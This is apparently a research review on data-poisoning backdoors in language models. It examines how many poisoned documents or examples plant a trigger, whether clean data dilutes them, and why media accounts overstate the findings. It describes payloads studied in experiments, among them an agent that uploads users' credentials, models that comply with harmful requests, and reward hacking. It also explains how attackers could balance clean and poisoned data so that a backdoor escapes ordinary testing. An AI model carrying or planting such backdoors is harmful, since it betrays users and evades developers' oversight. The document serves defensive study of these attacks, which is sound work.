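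The measurements during training narrow this range. According to Anthropic's charts, the backdoor appeared in the 600-million-parameter model after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents on all three corpora, and in the 2-billion-parameter model after roughly 100 to 200. If *b* were 0.5, the count should double between the smallest corpus and the largest. Anthropic describes the timing as nearly the same, so a clear doubling seems unlikely, but ranges this wide could hide a smaller increase.

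The poisoning rate varied more than the corpus size. The smallest corpus with 500 poisoned documents had one per 12 million tokens, while the corpus four times larger with 250 had one per 96 million. This eightfold difference is still small compared with the growth of real corpora, and the team did not run the comparison for models above 2 billion parameters. The same paper's fine-tuning experiments vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold at a fixed model size, but they start from an already pretrained model.

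Even with both effects combined, the team's results are consistent with some growth in the number of documents needed. Suppose that just over 100 documents are enough for the 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion tokens, and that the 13-billion-parameter model with 260 billion tokens needs all 250. The requirement would grow as the corpus size to the power of about 0.3. If that trend continued and the model grew as well, a corpus 100 times larger than the largest one tested would need about 1,000 documents. An attacker could still write that many, whereas proportional growth would require 25,000. This is an extrapolation, and models a hundred times larger may not learn backdoors in the same way.

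### What the team claimed and what others reported

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of backdoor and don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They also acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack that starts with poisoned pretraining data and survives realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models, and that earlier research found it harder to backdoor code or get around safety training than to make a model produce gibberish.

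Later experiments by Hu and colleagues give some support to the point about complexity. They used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish experiment, in a smaller corpus than the 13-billion-parameter model's, but the resulting command backdoor rarely worked. Their documents were also shorter, and they measured the backdoor after post-training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the payload.

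*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper about hidden backdoors in AI agents, notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models and that the payload was gibberish, not data theft. It interprets the experiments as making an attack on a leading model more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could give such a model a complex harmful behaviour.

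Many other accounts left out these limits. Anthropic titled its post "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", although the team had tested four sizes, none above 13 billion parameters. In a summary for their research group at Oxford, two of the paper's co-authors, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal (2025), wrote that the vulnerability exists "regardless of model size or training data volume". The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* states more accurately that as few as 250 documents could poison "every model we tested".

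Some news coverage went further. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* claimed that simple attacks could "shatter even today's most advanced LLMs" and make models "collapse instantly". The models in the experiments wrote normally until someone used the trigger, and none was among the most advanced of the time. In Fortune, Nolan (2025) wrote that the finding showed a few files can teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways", but the models in the pretraining experiments learned only to produce gibberish or German.

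The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* also used the phrase "regardless of model size", but explained that the backdoor was narrow and low-risk. In Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*, a blogger made a similar correction after seeing people on social media share the study as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed.

Some academic writing also states the result as a general rule. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents as a key finding that poisoning succeeds depending on the absolute number of poisoned samples, not their rate. According to the survey, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a broad assessment of risks from AI, highlighted the result as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. The experiments support that statement for simple backdoors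 in models of up to 13 billion parameters, with the uncertainty about model size described above.

Another exaggeration is about how long the damage lasts. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, an article for the University of Southampton, Sackley compared poisoned documents to drops that enter a network of pipes and wrote, "You can't filter them out later." Souly and colleagues didn't test whether developers could filter the documents out of a corpus, and in their Pythia experiments the German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data. Sackley also wrote that the poisoned model had over 13 billion parameters, but that was the size of only the largest one.

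## Adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning

In the pretraining experiments, the team varied the corpus only fourfold for any one model size, so clean data may still dilute the poison somewhat. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so researchers can train the same model many times and vary the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. In most of these experiments, the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor forms. But clean data can also make a backdoor stronger, and the ratio of clean to poisoned examples affects whether the backdoor behaviour appears only with the trigger.

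### A hundredfold increase in clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that refuses harmful requests. They wanted the model to keep refusing unless the request was followed by the Latin-sounding trigger from their Pythia experiments. Their datasets contained three kinds of example:

- harmless questions with ordinary answers
- harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer (the poison)
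- harmful questions without the trigger and with a refusal

The team always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so when the number of poisoned examples was fixed, only the number of harmless questions grew with the dataset. With 30 poisoned examples, a dataset of 1,000 had 30 refusals and 940 harmless questions, and a dataset of 100,000 had 30 refusals and 99,940 harmless questions.

The model trained on each dataset once, in batches of 32. With 1,000 examples, this takes about 31 gradient steps, with roughly one poisoned example per step. With 100,000 examples, it takes about 3,125 steps, with one poisoned example every hundred steps or so.

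This difference had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the poison count. The team trained five models for each combination of poison and clean data and highlighted the median result. The models mostly still refused harmful requests without the trigger. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests that contained a similar string instead of the trigger.

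The fine-tuning damaged the model in other ways, but the poison wasn't the main cause. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, a model fine-tuned without poison scored 50%, and the poisoned model scored 75%. The team thinks the two fine-tuned models scored lower partly because they explained an answer instead of giving its letter.

The team ran a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune through an online service. The backdoor switched the model's answers from English to German. The clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, and the poisoned examples were the same kind of question with the trigger added and a German answer. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three sizes. These counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset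 and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If success had depended on the rate, an attacker who needed 50 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset would have needed 5,000 in the largest.

The GPT-3.5-turbo experiment is in one respect a better test of dilution than the Llama experiment, because the added clean data was of the same kind as the poison. It also puts a fairly tight limit on how quickly the required poison count can grow. If one dataset needed 50 poisoned examples and another a hundred times larger needed 90, the exponent *a* from the start of the report would be about 0.13. The pretraining results are consistent with an exponent of about 0.3. However, the GPT-3.5-turbo limit is based on few runs, since the team trained only one model on the largest dataset for most poison counts.

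The team also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Adding clean data again had little effect, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The team couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

### Formulas for the number of poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues used the same formula-searching program as in their Pythia experiments to summarise these results. For Llama, it found

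ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives the number an attacker needs for a chosen attack success rate:

β = ln( ln *n* / ln(0.86/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.86)

For an ASR of 80%, ln(0.86/0.8) is about 0.072 and ln(1/0.86) is about 0.151. With *n* = 1,000, ln *n* is 6.91, so β = ln(6.91/0.072)/0.151, which is about 30.

The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo is

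ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

and the same steps give β = ln( ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.9). The table gives the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success.

| Dataset size | Llama formula | GPT-3.5-turbo formula | GPT-3.5-turbo experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 | 50 to 90 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 | 50 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 | 50 to 90 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 37.5 | 43 | not tested |

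In the Llama formula, β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so squaring the size of the dataset, for example from 1,000 to 1 million, adds fewer than five poisoned examples. This is true for any target success rate, not only 80%. For 50% success, the formula gives 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. The Llama formula can't give an ASR above 86% for any amount of poison, but the model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%. The formula is therefore wrong at high success rates, and 80% is close to its limit. The figure for a billion examples also comes from applying the formula to a dataset 10,000 times larger than any the team tested.

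The GPT-3.5-turbo formula doesn't match the team's measurements. At 50 poisoned examples, it predicts a success rate of 95% to 97%, but the team reports that the models passed 80% only between 50 and 90 examples. Rounding may be the cause, since the paper gives the base as 0.9, which could stand for any value from 0.85 to 0.95. With a base of 0.94, the formula would reach 80% at 54, 59 and 63 examples for the three dataset sizes, all inside the reported range. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't give a more precise value. But the rounded formula is clearly unsuitable for estimating how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

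The team's warnings about its Pythia formula apply to these two formulas as well. The team also chose the simplest formula that contained all the key variables and had an average error below one percentage point. Because a formula had to contain all the key variables, the presence of *n* is weak evidence that dataset size matters.

### A backdoor that needed more than 750 examples

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the amounts of both poisoned and clean data for a more harmful payload. Their backdoor makes an agent upload the user's credentials to an attacker's storage while it carries out an ordinary request. The trigger is a system date in 2026. The clean examples were similar conversations that differed from the poisoned ones almost only in having an earlier date and no upload.

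The team trained 161 models from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the dataset. It was commonly installed from about 1,000 poisoned examples, which is only 24% of the data when there are 3,181 clean examples. When the team grouped the models by poisoning rate instead, they found no steady trend.

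The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in this experiment, a much narrower range than in the one by Souly and colleagues, so the results can't rule out moderate dilution. If the required number of poisoned examples grew in proportion to the amount of clean data raised to the power 0.3, a fourfold increase in clean data would raise a requirement of 750 examples to about 1,140, and the differences between runs could easily hide this. In one setting, four models that differed only in their random seed had almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

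The minimum number of poisoned examples in this experiment was also much higher than the roughly 30 for Llama. The payloads, models and training settings all differed, and the learning rate alone can change the minimum severalfold.

### Poison that works only after clean data is added

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned datasets that had little or no effect until the team added clean examples. In their main experiment, they instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers, in requests that mentioned the trigger, the name "Michael". They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained no German.

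They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists. A model can learn a trait from seemingly unrelated text if another copy of the same model wrote it, which is called subliminal learning. The clean examples were number lists that Qwen3-8B wrote without the German instruction, for requests with other names or no name.

After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean examples to the same poisoned examples, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It never answered in German on prompts with other names or no name.

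The effect also appeared in experiments without subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names from an 1838 book. Training on these names can lead a model to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. Another experiment used a small image classifier trained to read handwritten digits. The poisoned images were the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labeled 7. The table shows the effect of the patch on other digits.

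| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Success without clean data | Success with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 0% | 72.0% with 100,000 clean examples |
| 19th-century answers, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 8.1% | 71.9% with 20,000 |
| 19th-century answers, Gemma-3-4b-it | 600 | 10% or less | 77.3% with 20,000 |
| Patched digits read as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 60.5% with 9,000 |

Adding clean data also makes training longer, which could have caused the increase. To test this, the team trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as in the largest mixture, and the model still never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data led to German answers on at most 4% of triggered prompts.

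The percentages for the 19th-century answers are probably too high. Another language model judged the responses, and when the team checked 220 that it had counted as successes, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century persona. But halving the percentages would still leave a large increase.

With the total fixed at 30,000 number lists, the success rate was highest at intermediate poisoning rates. It was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and 0% again when all of them were. The exact peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the same poisoning rate and peaked at 35%. For the bird names, Qwen3-8B's success rate was highest when between 2% and 15% of 5,000 examples were poisoned.

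The team suggests that poisoned examples alone don't establish whether the trait goes with the trigger or with the task, and that clean examples of the same task resolve the ambiguity. Whatever the cause, a developer who fine-tunes a model on a suspicious batch alone could conclude that the batch is harmless, even though it could create a backdoor once mixed with other data.

In the number-list experiments, the poisoned examples don't show the payload, whereas attackers usually write it into the poison. The language models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and in nearly all experiments the team trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The team didn't test pretraining, so the results don't show that a larger web corpus would strengthen a backdoor from 250 documents.

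### The minimum count

Clean data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 clean number lists with different amounts of poisoned data. The table shows how often the model answered triggered prompts in German after training.

| Poisoned examples | Share of the dataset | German answers to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.40% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.50% | 18% |
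| 650 | 0.65% | 33% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72% |

The total here is almost constant, so the table alone can't show whether the count or the rate sets the minimum. The team also varied the amount of clean data. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data diluted the poison. The highest rate of German answers in each run was 10% to 24% with 25,000 or 50,000 clean examples, but only 0% to 6% with 100,000 or 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, that rate was between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tried, up to 400,000.

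Adding clean data may therefore prevent a backdoor when the number of poisoned examples is close to the minimum, but a moderate increase in poison can compensate. If the number of poisoned examples needed were proportional to the amount of clean data, 500 among 25,000 clean examples would correspond to 8,000 among 400,000. In the experiment, 1,500 among 400,000 produced a stronger backdoor than 500 among 25,000. The team ran each setting with 500 poisoned examples only twice, so the size of the dilution effect is uncertain.

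The minimum may be partly due to the batch size used in training. With 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor never appeared in batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples. It appeared in one of three runs with batches of 128, and to some degree in all three with batches of 256. The larger batches contained about one poisoned example each on average, and the smaller ones far fewer. One poisoned example per batch can't be a general requirement, because the GPT-3.5-turbo attacks succeeded with a batch size of one, where nearly all batches contained no poison.

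Repeating poisoned examples can also partly substitute for having more distinct ones. The model answered in German on 72% to 77% of triggered prompts after ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, and on 84% after a single pass over ten times as many lists in the same proportions. Both setups took almost the same number of training steps.

A model may not need clean data to learn a backdoor if it is trained on enough poisoned examples. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone and learned it fully from 200,000. When clean data was mixed in, it needed only a few thousand poisoned examples.

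### Related and unrelated clean data

The type of clean data matters as well as the amount. In the German experiment, 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 clean number lists made Qwen3-8B answer in German on 34% of triggered prompts. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general questions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, the figure fell to 0%. When they replaced half of them, it fell to 28% or 10%, depending on who wrote the answers.

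The difference was smaller in an experiment on reward hacking, which means meeting a task's stated criterion without doing the task properly. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking after a system prompt (a standing instruction) that asked the model only to pass a grading script. The team then asked the models unrelated questions and measured how often they gave misaligned answers, such as encouraging crime or dangerous behaviour. One fifth of the data in every mixture was poisoned.

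| Clean data mixed with the reward-hacking examples | Misaligned answers under the grading prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca-20k (coding) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 6.0% |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so even the largest increase is modest. The pattern is still consistent with the results for the number lists, because clean examples that closely resembled the poison strengthened the effect most.

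For bird names, the most effective clean data was the modern names of the same birds, which raised the rate of 19th-century answers to 60% in Qwen3-8B with 200 poisoned examples out of 5,000. General instructions had no effect. In the digit experiment, the increase came only from clean digits 0 to 4, the same kind as the poisoned ones. Adding the same number of other clean digits reduced the success rate slightly, to 6.2%.

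Unrelated data can also remove a behaviour entirely if the poison has no trigger. The team trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which made it give misaligned answers to questions on other subjects. They then added 30,000 general instruction examples and repeated the test with a trigger on the poisoned examples. The original model gave misaligned answers to 4.8% of the questions.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger on the poison | Clean examples | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers without the trigger |
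|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | not applicable | 19% to 25% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | not applicable | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| 1,500 | An instruction to be an evil assistant | 30,000 | 49% to 54% | 3.3% to 5.4% |
| 6,000 | A meaningless tag | 30,000 | 39% to 44% | 3.6% or less |

Without a trigger, clean data diluted the poison until the model behaved almost as it had before, but with a trigger, the same clean data removed the behaviour only from prompts that lacked the trigger. The instruction to be evil may itself encourage misaligned answers, but the meaningless tag does not. These results match the earlier distinction between a behaviour that clean examples contradict directly and one tied to a string found only in the poison.

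This distinction may also explain why clean data made so little difference in the Llama experiment of Souly and colleagues. The examples most similar to the poison were refusals of harmful questions, and their number stayed fixed as the dataset grew. A developer who expands a real safety dataset would probably add refusals too. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo suggests that these wouldn't dilute the poison much, since the clean questions there were similar to the poisoned ones, but nobody has tested this for the harmful-request backdoor from these experiments.

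### How the share of poison affects the trigger

The poisoning rate still affects whether the payload appears only when the trigger is present. Pallakonda and colleagues checked this in the 63 models where the credential backdoor was installed. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models uploaded credentials on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within this limit.

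The models outside the limit had learned the payload, but they were much worse backdoors because a developer could notice the uploads during ordinary testing without knowing the trigger. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean examples to hide it, which in this experiment meant around 1,000 of each.

The problem is clearer in the image classifier. After training on 500 poisoned digits without any clean digits of the same kind, it classified almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but also 83.5% of the unpatched ones. Adding clean digits removed this error and kept the effect of the patch. Clarke and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and others, in which 90 poisoned examples gave a model a new persona on all prompts. After training on the same examples mixed with 3,000 harmless ones, the model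 showed the persona only with the trigger.

The relevant ratio seems to be between the poison and the clean examples that teach the model when not to show the payload, rather than between the poison and the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues included one refusal for every poisoned example, which may be why their Llama models refused harmful requests without the trigger even in the smallest dataset. The clean data doesn't always have to resemble the poison so closely. In the financial advice experiment, general instructions were enough when they outnumbered the poison by at least five to one.

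An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data could also write the necessary clean examples, though this might double the work. In pretraining, the developer supplies the clean text. Even in the 12-billion-token corpus with 250 poisoned documents, clean text outnumbered poison by about 29,000 to 1.

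## Why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor

In the fine-tuning experiments, clean data removed behaviours without a trigger but had little effect on those with one, probably because clean text almost never contains the attacker's trigger and so gives the model no evidence against the planted rule. Larger models may also learn a backdoor from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution in the pretraining runs. The evidence for the rare-trigger explanation is stronger, but much of it comes from classifiers and simple mathematical models, not language models in pretraining.

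### A trigger that clean text never contains

Suppose a model has learned to produce gibberish after a certain string. On clean documents without the string, this rule makes no difference to the model's predictions, so training on them puts no direct pressure on the model to unlearn it, however many there are. But if a clean document contains the string followed by ordinary text, the model predicts that text badly, and the gradient step weakens the rule.

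*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a paper about models that classify molecules, states this idea as a bound. It compares a clean classifier with one that behaves identically except that it gives the attacker's label to every input with the trigger:

error of the backdoored classifier ≤ error of the clean classifier + chance that a clean input contains the trigger and has a different label

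If one clean input in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the classifier's error on clean data. If none contain it, the backdoor adds no error. This bound applies to a classifier that already has the backdoor, so it explains why clean data wouldn't remove a backdoor but not how a model learns one from a few examples.

Clarke and colleagues tested the trigger's role by deleting the names from every example, poisoned and clean, in nine versions of their German experiment. The language model then never answered in German, even in versions where it had previously done so on more than 90% of triggered prompts. Without the names, the poisoned and clean examples were the same kind of request, so nothing in the request distinguished the cases where the trait applied. The result fits the rare-trigger explanation, but it comes from fine-tuning on number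 lists that didn't show the payload.

### A model with one weight

A very small model can illustrate when the poison count matters and when the poisoning rate does, but it proves nothing about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models.

The model has a single weight *w*, which links the trigger to the payload. At *w* = 1 the trigger fully produces the payload, and at *w* = 0 it has no effect. The corpus has *n* documents. Of these, *k* are poisoned and push *w* towards 1, while *m* are clean documents that contain the trigger and push *w* towards 0. The remaining documents have no effect on *w*. Training also includes a penalty of strength μ that discourages large weights. It minimises

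(1/*n*) × [*k*(*w* − 1)² + *m**w*²] + μ*w*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *k*(*w* − 1) + *m**w* + μ*n**w* = 0, and so

*w* = *k* / (*k* + *m* + μ*n*)

The penalty therefore has the same effect as μ*n* extra clean documents that contain the trigger. The table shows the result for 250 poisoned documents and the number of poisoned documents needed to reach *w* = 0.83.

| Corpus in documents | Clean documents with the trigger (*m*) | Penalty in documents (μ*n*) | *w* with 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed for *w* = 0.83 |
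|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 50 | 0.83 | 250 |
| 100 million | 0 | 50 | 0.83 | 250 |
| 10 million | 0 | 500 | 0.33 | 2,500 |
| 100 million | 0 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 50 | 0.19 | 5,250 |

In the first two rows, the penalty stays equivalent to 50 documents as the corpus grows, and the same 250 poisoned documents work at both sizes. In the third and fourth rows, μ is fixed at 0.00005, so the penalty grows with the corpus and the attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus. In the last row, the penalty is small, but 1,000 clean documents contradict the poison.

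A trigger may also appear occasionally in clean text. Suppose it appears in one clean document per million and the penalty stays at 50 documents. The attacker then needs 255 poisoned documents in a corpus of 1 million, 750 in a corpus of 100 million, and about 50,000 in a corpus of 10 billion. This number grows slowly at first, then almost in proportion to the corpus. Unless the trigger is absent from clean text, a poison count that barely changes over a limited range of corpus sizes may therefore not stay nearly constant in larger corpora.

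It's unclear which version of the penalty resembles real pretraining. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every gradient step. Its total effect depends on the number of steps, not directly on the number of documents, and a developer with a larger corpus may also use larger batches, which means fewer steps per document. Real models also share weights between many tasks, so clean text without the trigger could still disturb a backdoor. The German backdoor in Pythia weakened slowly during further clean training.

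The one-weight model also fails to reproduce the sharp threshold in the pretraining experiments. With a penalty of 50 documents, 100 poisoned documents give *w* = 0.67, but the gibberish attack failed completely with 100. One reason may be that the one-weight model leaves out the successive gradient steps on poisoned data that Souly and colleagues think a language model needs to learn the backdoor.

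A penalty can also weaken a backdoor while leaving ordinary abilities almost untouched. In the one-weight model, with a penalty of 5,000 documents, a pattern that appears in 1 million documents keeps a weight of 0.995, while a backdoor with 250 documents drops to 0.05. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) similarly found that some training settings made classifiers both accurate on clean data and resistant to backdoors.

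### Where the dilution argument fails

The formula can also be written in terms of rates. If ε = *k*/*n* is the poisoning rate by documents, then

*w* = ε / (ε + *m*/*n* + μ)

If the penalty strength μ and the share of clean documents that contain the trigger both stay fixed, only the poisoning rate matters. If the number of these documents, *m*, and the product μ*n* stay fixed instead, the terms that oppose the poison shrink as fast as the poisoning rate does, and only the poison count matters.

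Halder and colleagues prove a more general result about the damage that poison does to a model's performance on clean data. For a small poisoning rate ε, they show that the parameters move by roughly

ε × *H*⁻¹ × (difference between the gradients on clean and poisoned data)

Here *H* measures how steeply the loss on clean data rises as the parameters move away from their best values. At a fixed *H*, the parameters move in proportion to the poisoning rate, and the damage to clean performance is proportional to the square of the rate. Halving the rate therefore cuts the damage to a quarter.

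The proof requires the clean loss to rise in every direction, and an invented trigger can break this condition. If no clean document contains the trigger, changing how the model responds to it may leave the clean loss unchanged. *H* would then be zero in that direction, and the formula would no longer apply. This application to backdoors goes beyond the paper, which measures only general damage. The condition may also be too simple for ordinary damage, because damage in the paper's training runs scaled with a non-integer power of the poisoning rate.

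### What experiments show about common and rare triggers

The one-weight model predicts that the number of poisoned documents needed rises linearly with the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. *BFClass* (2021) found a nearly linear relationship in text classifiers. Its experiments used trigger words of different frequencies, and attacks with more common words needed more poison to succeed over 90% of the time. The line fitted to BERT, an older language model often used for classification, started above zero, so even a very rare trigger needed some poison.

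*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) kept the poisoning rate at 5% and tested four trigger words on IMDb film reviews. From most to least common in the training data, they were "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous". The attack succeeded more often with rarer words, and clean accuracy fell only slightly at each frequency. This supports the rare-trigger explanation, although the paper tested only four words, and they differ in more than frequency.

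*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes planting several triggers in one pretrained model and then fine-tuning it on clean data. Most triggers that appeared often in the clean data, even "the", were erased no more than the others. But when the clean task was to classify sentiment, "great" and "bad" lost much of their effect as triggers. The paper suggests that fine-tuning changes how the model processes words that are important for the task.

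This experiment tested whether a backdoor survives later training, not whether clean data prevents a model from learning it. Its result still suggests that *m* in the one-weight model shouldn't count every clean document with the trigger. The model may have learned a narrower rule than "produce the payload after every 'the'", and ordinary uses of "the" would barely contradict that narrower rule.

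*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside a language model. It studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during pretraining to switch its output from English to French. The model assembled the trigger in the first 10% to 20% of its layers, but simple classifiers that read the language from its internal activations labelled the triggered text as English well into the later layers.

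The paper concludes that the backdoor signal passes through a part of the model's internal space that normal language processing doesn't interfere with. If so, training on ordinary English and French might also leave the backdoor mostly undisturbed. However, the study examined a finished model and didn't vary the amount of clean data.

A direct test would be to pretrain the same model on the same amount of text with the same poison count, changing only how often the trigger appears in clean documents. The classifier experiments come close, but it is unclear whether anyone has run this test in pretraining. Souly and colleagues varied the amounts of poison and clean data when they trained models from scratch, but they used the same trigger throughout.

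### What the one-poison theorem proves

Peinemann and colleagues studied a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. They assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the size of the dataset *n*, the largest size *R* of a clean input, a limit on the model's outputs, and the strength of the penalty on large weights. The attacker doesn't need to know any individual clean example. Training minimises

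½ × (size of the weights)² + *C* × (sum of the losses on all examples)

where a larger *C* makes the penalty weaker. The attacker adds one example in a randomly chosen direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most inputs, so each clean example has only a small effect on the weight in that direction. The paper limits this overlap to τ, the largest cosine of the angle between the poisoned example and any clean one. With high probability, the backdoor works on every clean input if the size *r* of the poisoned example satisfies

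*r* > ½ × (*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*))

The term *n*τ*R* covers the worst case, in which all *n* clean examples counteract the poison. If *R* = 1, *C* = 1 and τ = 0.1, the poisoned example must have a size of about 100 in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 10,000 in a dataset of 100,000.

The requirement is much lower if the attacker knows a direction that clean data never uses, such as a pixel that is always black. Of the cases the theorem covers, this is the most similar to an invented trigger string. Here τ is zero and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*, which doesn't depend on *n*, so a single poisoned example of fixed size is enough for any amount of clean data. The paper also proves that the poisoned classifier gives the same predictions on clean inputs as one trained without the poison.

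This result depends on the paper weighing the penalty against the sum of the losses, so that the penalty doesn't get stronger as the dataset grows. If training instead minimised the average loss with a fixed penalty strength λ, *C* would equal 1/(λ*n*), and the poisoned example would have to be larger than √(λ*n*). An attacker who couldn't increase its size would need at least λ*n*/*r*² copies of it, a number proportional to the size of the dataset. So even in a direction that clean data never uses, the fixed count depends on the same assumption as in the one-weight model.

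The paper also extends the theorem to neural networks, but under stronger conditions. The layers must be very wide, training must change the initial weights only slightly, and the poisoned example's required size again depends on *n*. The experiments used seven datasets of images and tables and did not include language models. One poisoned example was enough to backdoor the models completely. On three of the datasets, that example was no larger than the largest clean input, so the theorem can greatly overestimate the size an attacker needs.

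### Directions in which clean data varies little

Most real data falls between the theorem's two cases and varies somewhat in every direction. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) found that the most effective trigger for a regularised linear model points in the direction in which the clean data varies least. According to Peinemann and colleagues' summary, the theory of Wang and colleagues, which uses the poisoning rate, also favours this direction when the clean data is normally distributed.

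The formulas of Seddik and Seddik imply the same result, although their text states the reverse. In their model, the trigger strength needed is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data in the trigger's direction, so a trigger can be a tenth as strong in a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation.

Seddik and Seddik present the trigger-detecting feature in their model as a theoretical counterpart to the near-constant poison count. The feature's effect on a triggered input grows with the fourth power of the trigger's strength, while the trigger's effect in a linear model grows with the square. On MNIST, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the feature and 15% of the time without it.

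The feature weakens the protection that extra clean data provides but doesn't eliminate it. With a fixed poison count, the required trigger strength grows as the fourth root of the dataset size. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times in the linear model. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size. It may have been strong enough from the start, but the theory provides no way to measure the strength of a string of text.

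### Clean data that separates the trigger from the task

Clarke and colleagues expressed their explanation of why clean data can strengthen a backdoor as a regression model with one input for the task and one for the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both. They assume that the task input is much larger, because the trigger is only a name. Fitting the poisoned data through the task input then takes a smaller weight than fitting it through the trigger, so the penalty on large weights favours the task.

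Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the task a poor explanation and moves the trait onto the trigger. For ordinary chat prompts that contain the trigger but not the task, the share of the trait that the model shows is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The penalty is equivalent to adding *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, none of which show the trait. For illustration, the team chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

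With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, and no amount of clean data can raise it above 77%. The experiment gave 0% and 72%, but the constants were chosen for illustration, so the close match is weak evidence.

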